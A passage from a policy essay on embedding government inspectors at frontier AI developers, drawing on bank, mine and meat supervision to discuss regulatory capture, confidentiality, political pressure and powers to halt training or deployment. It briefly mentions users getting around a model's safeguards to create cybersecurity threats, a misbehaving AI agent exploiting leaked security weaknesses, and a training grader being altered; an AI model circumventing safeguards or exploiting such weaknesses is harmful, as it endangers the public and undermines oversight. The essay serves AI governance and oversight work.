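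The New York Fed later placed Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded her colleagues. In January 2012 her team questioned Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, whose regulators wanted it to hold more capital. *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* recounts that Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal legal but shady. After the meeting, one examiner suggested telling Goldman not to mistake the team's curiosity for criticism.

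Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. In May 2012 Silva spent about 40 minutes urging her to change this finding. She refused, and the New York Fed fired her a week later, after seven months in the job. The Fed denied that the firing was connected to her examination, according to Hedge Fund Alpha, and Goldman rejected her concerns. ProPublica reported that a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether the Fed had retaliated against her.

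The recordings don't show who was right about Goldman's policy, and managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule an examiner. The conversation about Santander is better evidence of capture, because the examiners worried about the bank's feelings just after discussing a deal their own leader thought was shady. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* describes another unhappy team, at JPMorgan, where examiners complained that they could not do their jobs and some asked for transfers. At the time, JPMorgan was losing about $6 billion on the trades known as the London Whale.

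Both kinds of capture could be worse in AI because of the gaps in pay and expertise that Wills describes. Most of the private employers who would pay well for an AI inspector's knowledge are the companies under inspection. Many employees of these companies sincerely believe that their own company is the most careful and that slowing it down would only help a more reckless rival. An inspector who came to agree would think leniency served the public. Social ties like those METR has disclosed would make this more likely.

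### Remedies and their costs

Wills's 2025 paper lists ways to keep inspectors independent, mostly taken from banking. Many of these take experts away from inspection work or discourage them from applying, which is a bigger problem in AI than in banking because so few people understand AI systems.

**Rotation.** The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team to a different bank every five years, and team leads must change position every ten. In 2018 these rules covered only 23% of its large-bank staff, and a team lead could stay at the same bank by switching to another subject. There is little direct evidence that rotation prevents capture. If capture can set in within three weeks, as the supervisor quoted in Beim's report thought, a five-year limit is much too slow. Rotation also makes jobs harder to fill, which is why the NRC now lets resident inspectors stay for ten years instead of seven.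 An AI agency could move only team heads every three years or so, and stagger everyone else's moves so that somebody always knows the company well.

**Cooling-off periods.** Federal law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking pay from that bank for one year after leaving the government. More junior examiners can immediately work for a bank they examined. Wills suggests a period of several years, but GAO warns that too many limits on future careers reduce the supply of talent. A machine-learning engineer who could not work for any developer for three years afterward would probably never become an inspector.

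A better rule would ban all inspectors from working for the company they inspected until a year after they leave the job, and would pay them during that year. If 25 to 40 inspectors left each year and all received the $195,200 salary assumed earlier, this would cost $4.9 million to $7.8 million, about a seventh of the inspectorate's estimated budget. The true cost would be lower, because some would retire or take other jobs.

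The agency would also need rules for people who join from industry. OCC examiners may not examine a bank that employed them in the past two years. Under a similar rule, a former OpenAI engineer could join the team at another developer, but she might still own OpenAI shares she received as pay, which would give her a stake in a rival of the company she inspected. She should have to sell the shares first, which can be difficult when a company is privately owned. The agency would also have to check for conflicts when it assigned people. The Fed's scheduling software does this automatically, but the OCC still had no such check in October 2024, according to GAO.

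**Working off site.** In 2013, international reviewers advised the OCC to move its examiners out of the banks where practical, partly because they might become too familiar with the managers. The OCC began to plan the move, but its head, Joseph Otting, cancelled it in 2017 as impractical, as American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported. The New York Fed had already decided to move its teams out. The two agencies supervise many of the same banking groups, so comparing their results could have been very informative, but neither seems to have published a comparison. Working off site may not have helped Segarra, whose dispute was with her own managers. AI inspectors could work mainly from a government office and visit the developer for interviews and for records that cannot leave the building, though they would hear less from worried employees.

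**Comparing companies.** If inspectors examine how five developers monitor their internal agents, and only one team of inspectors finds no problems, that team's managers can ask why. A single group of specialists could do all five examinations, which would make good use of scarce experts. The main drawbacks are that the specialists would know each company less well and would learn the secrets of several rivals. There is little direct evidence from banking on how much these comparisons reduce capture, but they sacrifice so little expertise that an AI agency should make them from the start.

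**Overlapping agencies.** Two agencies are harder to capture than one. Work by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that a second examiner does notice problems, since banks failed more often in states where the local examiners were much more lenient than the federal ones. But each agency may assume that the other is watching. The Fed's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in the JPMorgan office behind the London Whale trades and planned to examine it, but never did, and never discussed this with the OCC. A second full inspectorate for AI would double the number of experts the government had to find. A small team from another agency could more realistically repeat a few examinations each year.

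**Outside review.** The reviewers who visited the OCC in 2013 also questioned the goal, in its vision statement, of helping banks compete with other financial companies, and the OCC revised the statement. In 2019 GAO found that examination teams had to delete drafts of important documents, so nobody could check later whether they had softened a finding. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations, but GAO now counts seven as implemented. For example, examiners must record why a proposed finding did not reach the final letter to the bank. This kind of review needs few experts, but the OCC did not report this recording requirement until October 2022, more than three years after GAO asked for it. An AI inspectorate would need a yearly review by people who could publish their conclusions without the agency's permission.

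**An assigned dissenter.** One team member can be assigned to argue against the team's conclusions, which adds little work if members take turns. Segarra challenged her colleagues much as Beim had recommended and lost her job, which suggests that a dissenter needs protection more than a title. OCC examiners can take a disagreement to an ombudsman outside their chain of command, though not anonymously, and the agency forbids retaliation. An AI agency could also require that dissenting opinions stay in the file, where the outside reviewers would see them.

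These remedies would achieve little if the developers ran the inspectorate. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body in which every member company has a board seat and may lend staff to help write the audit rules. It responds to concerns about capture by noting that any form of regulation carries that risk, but board seats would give developers influence they would otherwise have to win.

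### Pressure from the White House

CAISSI, the government body best placed to supply inspectors, has been moving closer to the president. In October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

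The request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office became public on 8 November, when two former government officials told the Associated Press about it. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared the administration might change or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, according to the AP story on ABC News. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money.

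A warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it, and nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding. But outsiders could hardly tell if it had, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports. Members of Congress started asking why in August. An informal arrangement is also harder to oversee than a formal one, which would at least leave a written order. CAISSI's leaders have little protection if they resist the White House. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

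Developers have their own reasons to worry about political control. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

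A federal court in California had reached a different conclusion in August about a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

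The dispute shows why a company might fear inspectors, although it did not involve any. An inspector would spend much of the week learning how a developer can change its models, and an official who wanted to call that ability a threat could use the inspector's notes. A developer that expected this would tell inspectors as little as the law allowed, so inspectors would be less likely to hear about real dangers.

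Political favours could be harder to detect than political punishment. A company that faces an unfair investigation can complain publicly or sue. If an official quietly told inspectors to ignore a problem at a friendly company, the company would have no reason to object.

### Protecting inspectors from politicians

Congress could use several protections, which differ in how well they work against each kind of pressure.

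| Protection | Against the company | Against the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for the agency's leaders | Little effect | Useful, but only if courts enforce them |
| Funding from compulsory fees | May increase the company's influence | Makes budget threats less effective |
| Written grounds for each major action | Exposes unexplained leniency | Exposes orders with no safety reason |
| An inspector general | Can investigate favours and conflicts | Weaker, because the president can try to dismiss them |
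| Court review | Lets the company challenge unfair demands, but also cause delay | Strong, but slow |

Fixed terms have become a less reliable safeguard. Members of the commission that runs the NRC serve for five years, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without citing any of these grounds. A single director would have even less protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not limit the grounds on which the president could remove the lone head of a consumer finance agency.

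Compulsory fees would protect the inspectorate's budget from a hostile president or Congress, but GAO says funding by regulated companies can threaten a regulator's independence. The danger is smaller if companies cannot choose a different regulator.

Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside government agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, refers suspicious cases to the Treasury's inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. An AI inspectorate should therefore also answer to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

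Courts are harder for a president to control, but the Anthropic cases show their limits. The company won under one law and lost under another, and judges may be reluctant to question officials who cite national security. Review would be easier if inspectors had to record why they opened each deep examination, because a judge could then compare the reason with the evidence the inspectors had at the time. Routine questions should be exempt, or the paperwork would take away the flexibility that makes supervision useful.

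### Who should control the inspectors?

Completely independent inspectors who could stop a training run would be unelected officials with great power over the economy and perhaps over national security. If voters think the inspectors are holding back useful technology, or letting companies take too many risks, they should be able to elect someone who will change the policy.

Whatever their merits, the Fed's recent changes are a reasonable example of how this can work. Bowman, whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed, published new principles that apply to every bank, so critics could read them and object. Privately telling examiners to drop a finding against one bank would have been much worse.

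A 1998 tax law makes it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. Congress could adopt the same rule for AI inspections, so that the president could set general policy in public but could not choose which developer to investigate or dictate the inspectors' findings. Inspectors should still be free to contact the White House themselves, because they may need to warn it about an emergency.

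## How would secrets be protected?

Developers will tell inspectors as little as they can if they expect the government to leak what they share. An embedded team could learn several kinds of secrets, and different people would want each kind.

| What inspectors might learn | Who would want it | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign governments, criminals | Let a thief run the model without the company's safeguards |
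| Training methods | Rival developers at home and abroad | Cost the company its lead and speed up everyone else |
| What an unreleased model can do | Rivals, foreign militaries, investors | Push rivals to hurry |
| Security weaknesses, in the company or in software that others use | Hackers, or a misbehaving AI agent | Allow an attack before anyone fixes the weakness |
| News of a delay, an incident or an order to stop | Traders | Let insiders profit at other investors' expense |

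Traders have more reason to be interested in what inspectors know now that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. An inspector would probably have known this before investors did.

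A developer already trusts many of its own employees with some of these secrets, so another 16 people would add little to the risk inside the company. The new danger would be at the agency, where one break-in could expose every developer's secrets at once.

Inspectors could also make theft less likely. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven security regimes in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their strictest option for AI includes in-person inspections and government attempts to break into the developer's systems. They consider it the most capable of defending against foreign states, and also the most burdensome for companies. Inspectors who found a serious weakness in a developer's defences might prevent more theft than their own access risked.

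### The rules for bank supervisors

US bank regulators treat most of what they learn or write about a bank as confidential supervisory information. The Fed's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020) apply this term to examination reports, letters to the bank, some requests for documents, and anything derived from these. The Fed owns this information even when it is in the bank's files, so a bank may not publish a Fed letter that criticises it. The bank may still share a document it wrote for its own purposes, such as a business plan, although the Fed's copy is confidential.

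A bank may pass the information on to:

- its own directors and staff, and those of affiliated companies, when the business requires it;
- its outside lawyers and auditors;
- other contractors who need it for their work and agree in writing not to use it for anything else.

The Fed can share this information with other bank regulators. Most other government agencies, including the police, have to ask the Fed's general counsel in writing. Anyone else must show a substantial need that outweighs the need for secrecy. Even a person who receives a subpoena must normally decline to answer and refer the matter to the Fed, unless a federal court has ordered disclosure after giving the Fed a chance to object.

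The Fed's staff may not give nonpublic information to outsiders without authorisation. The OCC's ban also covers people who have left the agency (Code of Federal Regulations, *Persons and entities with access to OCC information; prohibition on dissemination*, 2024). An OCC penalty table lists up to ten years in prison for unauthorised disclosure under a law against stealing government property, or up to one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less.

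The courts have since weakened that threat. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a consultant had got advance news of a health agency's payment rates and passed it to hedge fund traders. A federal appeals court held that the health agency's plans were not property or a "thing of value" under the criminal laws prosecutors had used. OCC (2026) cites the case in proposing to delete the mention of criminal penalties from its rules. The OCC also believes that the mention discourages banks from sharing information lawfully.

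Someone who stole a developer's training method from an inspectorate would still be taking valuable private property. A government plan to halt a training run, like the health agency's payment rates, might not count as property. Other laws would cover some of that gap. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired, and the STOCK Act of 2012 bars federal employees from trading on what they learn at work. Congress could cover the rest by making it a crime to leak the results of an AI inspection or trade on them.

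The OCC gives two main reasons for secrecy. Published criticism could frighten a bank's depositors into withdrawing their money all at once. Banks and examiners would also be less candid with each other if they expected the public to read their exchanges.

The fear of a bank run hardly applies to AI, because a developer has no depositors who could all withdraw their money in a day. The argument about candour applies better, because an engineer is more likely to admit that nobody has tested the monitoring for months if the admission won't be in the newspapers. It is hard to measure how much confidentiality increases candour in banking, since nobody can count what banks would have withheld without it.

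### Two leaks from bank supervisors

Hackers read the email of about 103 bank regulators at the OCC between May 2023 and early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). They had broken into an administrator's account, which gave them access to roughly 150,000 messages. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors, and some of the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

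The OCC learned of the hackers from a Microsoft security team, which warned it on 11 February 2025. The agency confirmed the break-in the next day and notified Congress of a major security incident on 8 April, eight weeks after the warning (OCC, 2025). It was still unclear then who the hackers were.

According to BeyondMachines, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded to the breach by sending the OCC much less information electronically. The breach therefore made supervision harder. After a similar breach at an AI inspectorate, a developer would have a good excuse to stop sending weekly training data, and the inspectors might miss a fault in a run already under way.

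The bank regulators did not announce a common approach to sensitive data until July 2026. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that they will limit how much of it they send and store, and will sometimes read it at the bank instead. They also promised to tell banks about a breach within 72 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours, while nobody can enforce the regulators' promise. A law on AI inspection should hold the inspectorate to a deadline for reporting breaches at least as strict as the developers'.

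Insiders can leak secrets too. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, and assigned him to advise a bank he had recently supervised. Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him confidential documents about the bank, and Bansal shared some of them with colleagues at Goldman. Both men pleaded guilty to a minor charge of stealing government property and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Fed in 2016.

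Prosecutors might find that charge harder to bring after *Blaszczak*. The cooling-off period proposed earlier would have kept Bansal away from Goldman's work for that bank, but only if it covered his new employer's clients as well as the bank itself. It would not have stopped Gross from helping a friend. An AI inspectorate would have to expect similar requests, because most of its former staff would work for developers and still know people at the inspectorate.

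### Safeguards and what they cost

The OCC breach is a good reason to keep as little as possible at the agency. Inspectors could read most original records on the company's computers and take away only their own notes. A hacker who broke into the agency would then find conclusions but no training code. The OCC has long applied a similar rule to outsiders who see its files. Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids them to copy the information or remove it from the premises without permission.

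Under this arrangement, inspectors could not use their own search tools unless the company installed them, and the company could change a record after they had read it. Inspectors could detect changes by keeping a digital fingerprint of each important file, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the file. They should also be free to take notes, which the FRONTIER Act would let a company forbid its annual auditor from doing.

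The weights need the strictest protection. Inspectors can send the model tasks and read its answers without being able to download it. If they need to study its inner workings, they can use an isolated computer at the company. Because the weights stay at the company, inspectors can't repeat an experiment in a government laboratory, and they depend on the company to load the version they asked for. A fingerprint of the weights would help them check that two tests used the same version.

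Logging what inspectors search for and open would discourage them from browsing out of curiosity and help investigators trace a leak. But a company that could read the logs would know what the inspectors suspected. In the imaginary eight-week training run, a search for changes to the grader would have told the engineers which part of the run was in question. The inspectorate's own security staff should therefore keep the detailed logs and give the company the relevant part only if a leak is suspected. Inspectors could further hide their interest by requesting the same broad set of records every week and searching within it.

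For the most sensitive material, such as full training code, a rule could require two inspectors to approve access and be present together. A corrupt inspector would then need an accomplice. The rule would take substantial time from a small team. If each of 16 inspectors spent one day a week on such material, working in pairs would halve the amount they could read, equivalent to losing eight of the team's 80 working days each week. The second person should not be a company employee, who could tell the company what the inspector was looking at.

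Security clearances would help exclude people with undisclosed foreign ties or serious debts. They would also let inspectors receive intelligence about who was trying to steal from the developer. A clearance doesn't guarantee that someone will protect secrets, since Edward Snowden had one when he copied a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. The checks can take months and exclude most foreign citizens. CAISSI already hires only Americans, so this exclusion would mainly affect contracted evaluators, some of whose best people may be foreign.

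The government already bars many bank examiners from owning shares in banks. AI inspectors and their spouses need a broader ban, covering developers, their main suppliers of chips and computing power, and cryptocurrencies. They could still own funds that invest across the whole market. The ban would stop the simplest way to profit from a secret, but an inspector could still tip off a friend. It would interfere little with inspectors' daily work, but it might put off engineers who hold a lot of technology shares.

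### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

A leaked bank examination mostly hurts the bank, but a finding about an AI model can endanger people who have nothing to do with the developer. A December 2026 dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, showed this.

In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers found with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them posed little danger.

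The next discoveries were more serious. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and the newest standards do not share the weaknesses. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the details. They would not publish their methods or even the exact dates of the discoveries, perhaps because the dates could help others work out how the models found the weaknesses.

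On 2 December, the NSA and technology companies warned that some important cryptography was weaker than people had believed. The warning was vague, but the price of bitcoin still fell dramatically, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. An inspector who had known a month earlier could have made a lot of money, and a foreign government that obtained the inspector's notes would have learned which mathematics to study.

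The NSA wants much tighter control of this research. Reuters' sources described draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the NSA see significant findings first. It was unclear whether the rules would be binding. The same sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, although VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether all three had.

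Sam Altman supported the government's right to decide who sees what and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of Reuters' sources added that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The critics are probably right that the secret won't last. A few months of secrecy could still be useful, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, and other organisations need time too.

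Inspectors would need separate rules for findings like these. They could split a finding into an ordinary part and a classified annex. The ordinary part might record that a model can discover weaknesses in widely used cryptography, that 40 employees can use it without special approval, and that the company must cut that number to ten by Friday. The annex would name the affected method and explain the mathematics, and only the few people who had to judge the weakness would read it. Most inspectors could do their job without the annex.

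Classification can keep information from people who need it. Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work, according to one of Reuters' sources, and engineers without clearances could not read about a problem they had to fix. Inspectors at other developers might not learn that they should look for the same capability. Each annex should therefore name the people at the company who need it, and its classification should expire once the repair is done, unless an official gives a new reason to keep it secret.

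The NSA should not be the only agency to decide how long that takes. It has more of the necessary experts than any other agency, but its work includes breaking codes, and it could prefer to keep a weakness secret so that it can use it. In this case it did warn the public, and VandeHei reported that it acted sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA has also lost dangerous secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency, and within weeks other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

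### What secrecy can hide

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The government seems to review the models without standing access, so this is not embedded inspection. VandeHei thought the government handled the cryptography problem well. He may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the right models or treated all the companies alike.

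Weak supervision of a bank can stay hidden until after the bank fails. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this only in April, when the Fed published a review of its own mistakes. The Fed had a reason to keep the findings secret, because publishing them earlier might have caused the run on the bank sooner. An AI inspectorate would have a much weaker reason to hide that a developer had ignored its findings.

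Bank regulators now accept that they have kept too much secret. The OCC concedes that its current rules limit the public's ability to understand how it supervises banks. Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) wrote to officials at four agencies, agreeing that confidentiality is useful but asking them to reform the rules as part of making supervision more accountable. In January, Bowman announced a review of the Fed's rules, partly to reduce the potential for abuse by supervisors, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

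The OCC's proposal would help banks more than the public. It would let a bank share confidential information without permission, usually under conditions, in six situations, such as merger talks or the hiring of a senior executive. The agency took comments until 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*.

The proposal would also end the heightened protection of information after 25 years, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. Delayed publication is a good idea for AI, but 25 years is far too long. If rivals are only months behind, most training secrets will lose their value within two or three years. An inspectorate could publish findings about management after six months, findings that reveal training methods after three years, and security weaknesses once the affected companies have fixed them. Even a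 six-month delay would be too long for the public to influence a decision about a model already in use, and an agency that wanted to avoid embarrassment might keep asking for extensions.

Reports to legislators can be much faster. A committee of Congress with cleared staff could read unredacted findings within days and question the inspectors in private, which Byrne's committee could not do with METR's report. Members of Congress could also change the inspectorate's budget or legal powers. They could not tell voters what they had read, though, and a committee friendly to the industry might ask few questions. GAO could help by checking a sample of the evidence and publishing its opinion of the inspectors' work.

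The public should also know how much has been redacted. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, and a government inspectorate could go further by publishing the number of redactions, the broad reason for each and who requested it. This would take little work and could start immediately. Readers still could not judge the missing evidence, and the categories would have to be broad because a label such as "cryptography" could reveal sensitive information.

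In the imaginary training run, the inspectorate might brief the committee in week six, when it presented its results to the company. A month later it could announce that it had found and corrected a training fault at one developer, without naming the company. After three years it could publish the full finding, removing any method that was still valuable and listing each removal.

None of this would help if the agency suppressed the finding before the committee heard of it, so inspectors would also need a safe way to go around their managers. The option that Mitch and colleagues consider strictest includes whistleblower reporting and protection, but the strength of that protection would depend heavily on the wording of the law. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off some flights.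 Federal law protects most such disclosures unless a statute specifically forbids them, and only an agency regulation had forbidden this one.

If Congress wrote strict secrecy into an AI inspection statute, an inspector who went to the press would probably lose whistleblower protection. That is reasonable for disclosures of model weights or cryptographic attacks. The statute should therefore also let inspectors report any finding, including a classified one, to an inspector general, GAO or cleared members of the congressional oversight committee without needing permission.

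## What could an inspector do about a danger?

An inspector at a frontier developer would find many problems that don't justify stopping a training run, and perhaps a few that are too urgent to handle by letter. Bank supervisors have responses for both, ranging from a phone call to closing the bank.

### From a question to a halt

The table lists eight steps an AI inspectorate could take, from mildest to most severe. The other columns describe the nearest equivalent in US banking.

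| Step for AI | Bank equivalent | Who decides | Proof required | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Request for records or a meeting | Any examiner | None | Complaint to the examiner's managers |
| Written finding | Matter requiring attention | The team, after its managers review the letter | At the Fed, significant harm or a significant probability of it | Inside the agency |
| Deadline | Date in the finding, or "immediately" for urgent ones | The team and its managers | Same as the finding | Inside the agency |
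| Formal order | Cease-and-desist order | Senior officials | An unsafe practice or broken law, proved at a hearing unless the bank consents | Federal appeals court |
| Fine | Civil money penalty | Senior officials | A violation, with recklessness or intent for larger fines | Hearing, then appeals court |
| Limits on activity | Cap on the bank's growth | Senior officials | Same as a formal order | Same as a formal order |
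| Halted deployment | Temporary order to stop a practice at once | Senior officials | The practice is likely to weaken the bank seriously before a hearing could finish | District court, within 10 days |
| Halted training | Closing the bank | Usually the authority that chartered it | Insolvency or a similarly grave condition | Court, after the closure |

Most problems at banks go no further than a written finding. When one does lead to a formal order, the bank usually consents, so the agency seldom has to prove its case.

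Limits on activity can last for years. In February 2018, after a scandal over fake customer accounts, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025. An AI inspectorate could cap the number of chips that run a developer's internal agents, or the number of employees who may use a new model.

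The last row of the table is a poor match because closing a bank ends the bank, while a developer whose training run stops for a week still has its staff, customers and older models. Stopping a run should therefore require less proof than closing a bank, and inspectors should not have to try every milder step first.

Wills argues that graduated powers encourage cooperation, because a company that shares information and responds to concerns can expect lighter oversight. This works only if the company believes supervisors will escalate when it doesn't respond.

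### Sixteen months at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the bank's failure lists what its supervisors noticed and did, with dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Examiners notice weaknesses in how the bank manages interest-rate risk, but write no finding about them |
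| November 2021 | They issue six findings about how the bank would cope if depositors withdrew their money |
| May 2022 | They issue three more, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They lower the management rating, which had been satisfactory since 2017, and start to draft an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | They issue their first finding on interest-rate risk |
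| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw $42 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | California's bank regulator closes the bank |

The supervisors had identified the bank's vulnerability to withdrawals 16 months before the withdrawals came. When the bank failed, they had been drafting the enforcement agreement for about seven months and had not delivered it. They were also still planning to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk.

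The bank's managers were mainly to blame for its failure, and tougher supervision in 2022 might have come too late, because the bank had already bought the bonds. But the supervisors clearly had the legal power to act. They could have proposed a formal order or limited the bank's growth. The review found that they kept gathering evidence before acting. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

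An AI law should therefore make escalation the default. If a developer misses the deadline set in a finding, the case could move to the next step automatically unless a named official explains in writing why it should wait, for example because a repair needs another week.

### Inspectors who can stop work on the spot

A US mine inspector can order people out of a dangerous area without waiting for senior officials. Under the Mine Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except those needed to fix the problem. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt someone before the company can remove it. The order lasts until an inspector decides the danger has gone. The company has 30 days to appeal to an independent commission, but the miners stay out in the meantime. Judges generally uphold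 an order that was reasonable on the facts the inspector had, even if the danger turns out to have been smaller than it seemed.

When the company sends miners home because of an order, the law also requires it to pay them for the rest of their shift, even if the commission later cancels the order.

This power works best against a danger with a clear location, such as gas in a tunnel, and is less useful against bad management. In 2009, inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders for repeated serious violations at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. This kind of order doesn't require imminent danger, but it also cleared only one area at a time. The company fixed each problem and went back to work. In April 2010, an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners. If an AI inspectorate stopped several of a company's runs for similar reasons, it should treat the pattern as evidence about the company's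 management and move to a formal order.

Federal meat inspectors examine every carcass at the slaughterhouses they cover, and a company may not sell the meat without their mark of inspection. If inspectors see contamination, they can stop the line or refuse the mark. They must promptly tell the company why. The company can appeal to the inspector's supervisor, but it can't sell the meat while it waits.

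A mine can operate until an inspector objects, but a slaughterhouse needs an inspector's approval for everything it sells. It must therefore close if the government cannot supply inspectors. In 2013, when budget cuts threatened to send meat inspectors home for up to 15 days, the Agriculture Department warned that about 6,300 plants would have to shut. Congress moved $55 million to keep the inspectors at work. If every new AI model needed an inspector's approval, a shortage of inspectors would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

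### The models the government stopped in June 2026

The US government has already taken a frontier model off the market without inspectors or a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use). The department cited reports that users could get around the safeguards and create cybersecurity threats. According to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

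The order covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department let a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos on 26 June, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). It lifted the controls four days later, 18 days after imposing them.

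The episode shows that officials can stop the use of a model within hours. But the law they used was designed for something else, so a rule about foreigners also cut off American customers, and a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued the government over its loss of access. The order restricted who could use the models but not how Anthropic was training the next one.

By October the administration had a broader framework for approving models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. Developers can't plan for criteria they haven't seen, and courts will find it hard to tell whether officials applied them fairly.

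### Proposals to block release or training

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give the government the least power. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

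In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that this requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up with the evaluations. That is a serious weakness, because the centre is still very small. The deadline does, however, protect developers from the kind of shutdown that slaughterhouses faced in 2013. A fairer compromise would be to let a developer release the model to a limited group of users if the agency misses the deadline, and to the public once the evaluation is finished.

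Anthropic went further eight days later. Amodei argued that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In the accompanying framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency could act when:

- the developer has not published the required reports or evaluation;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
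- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
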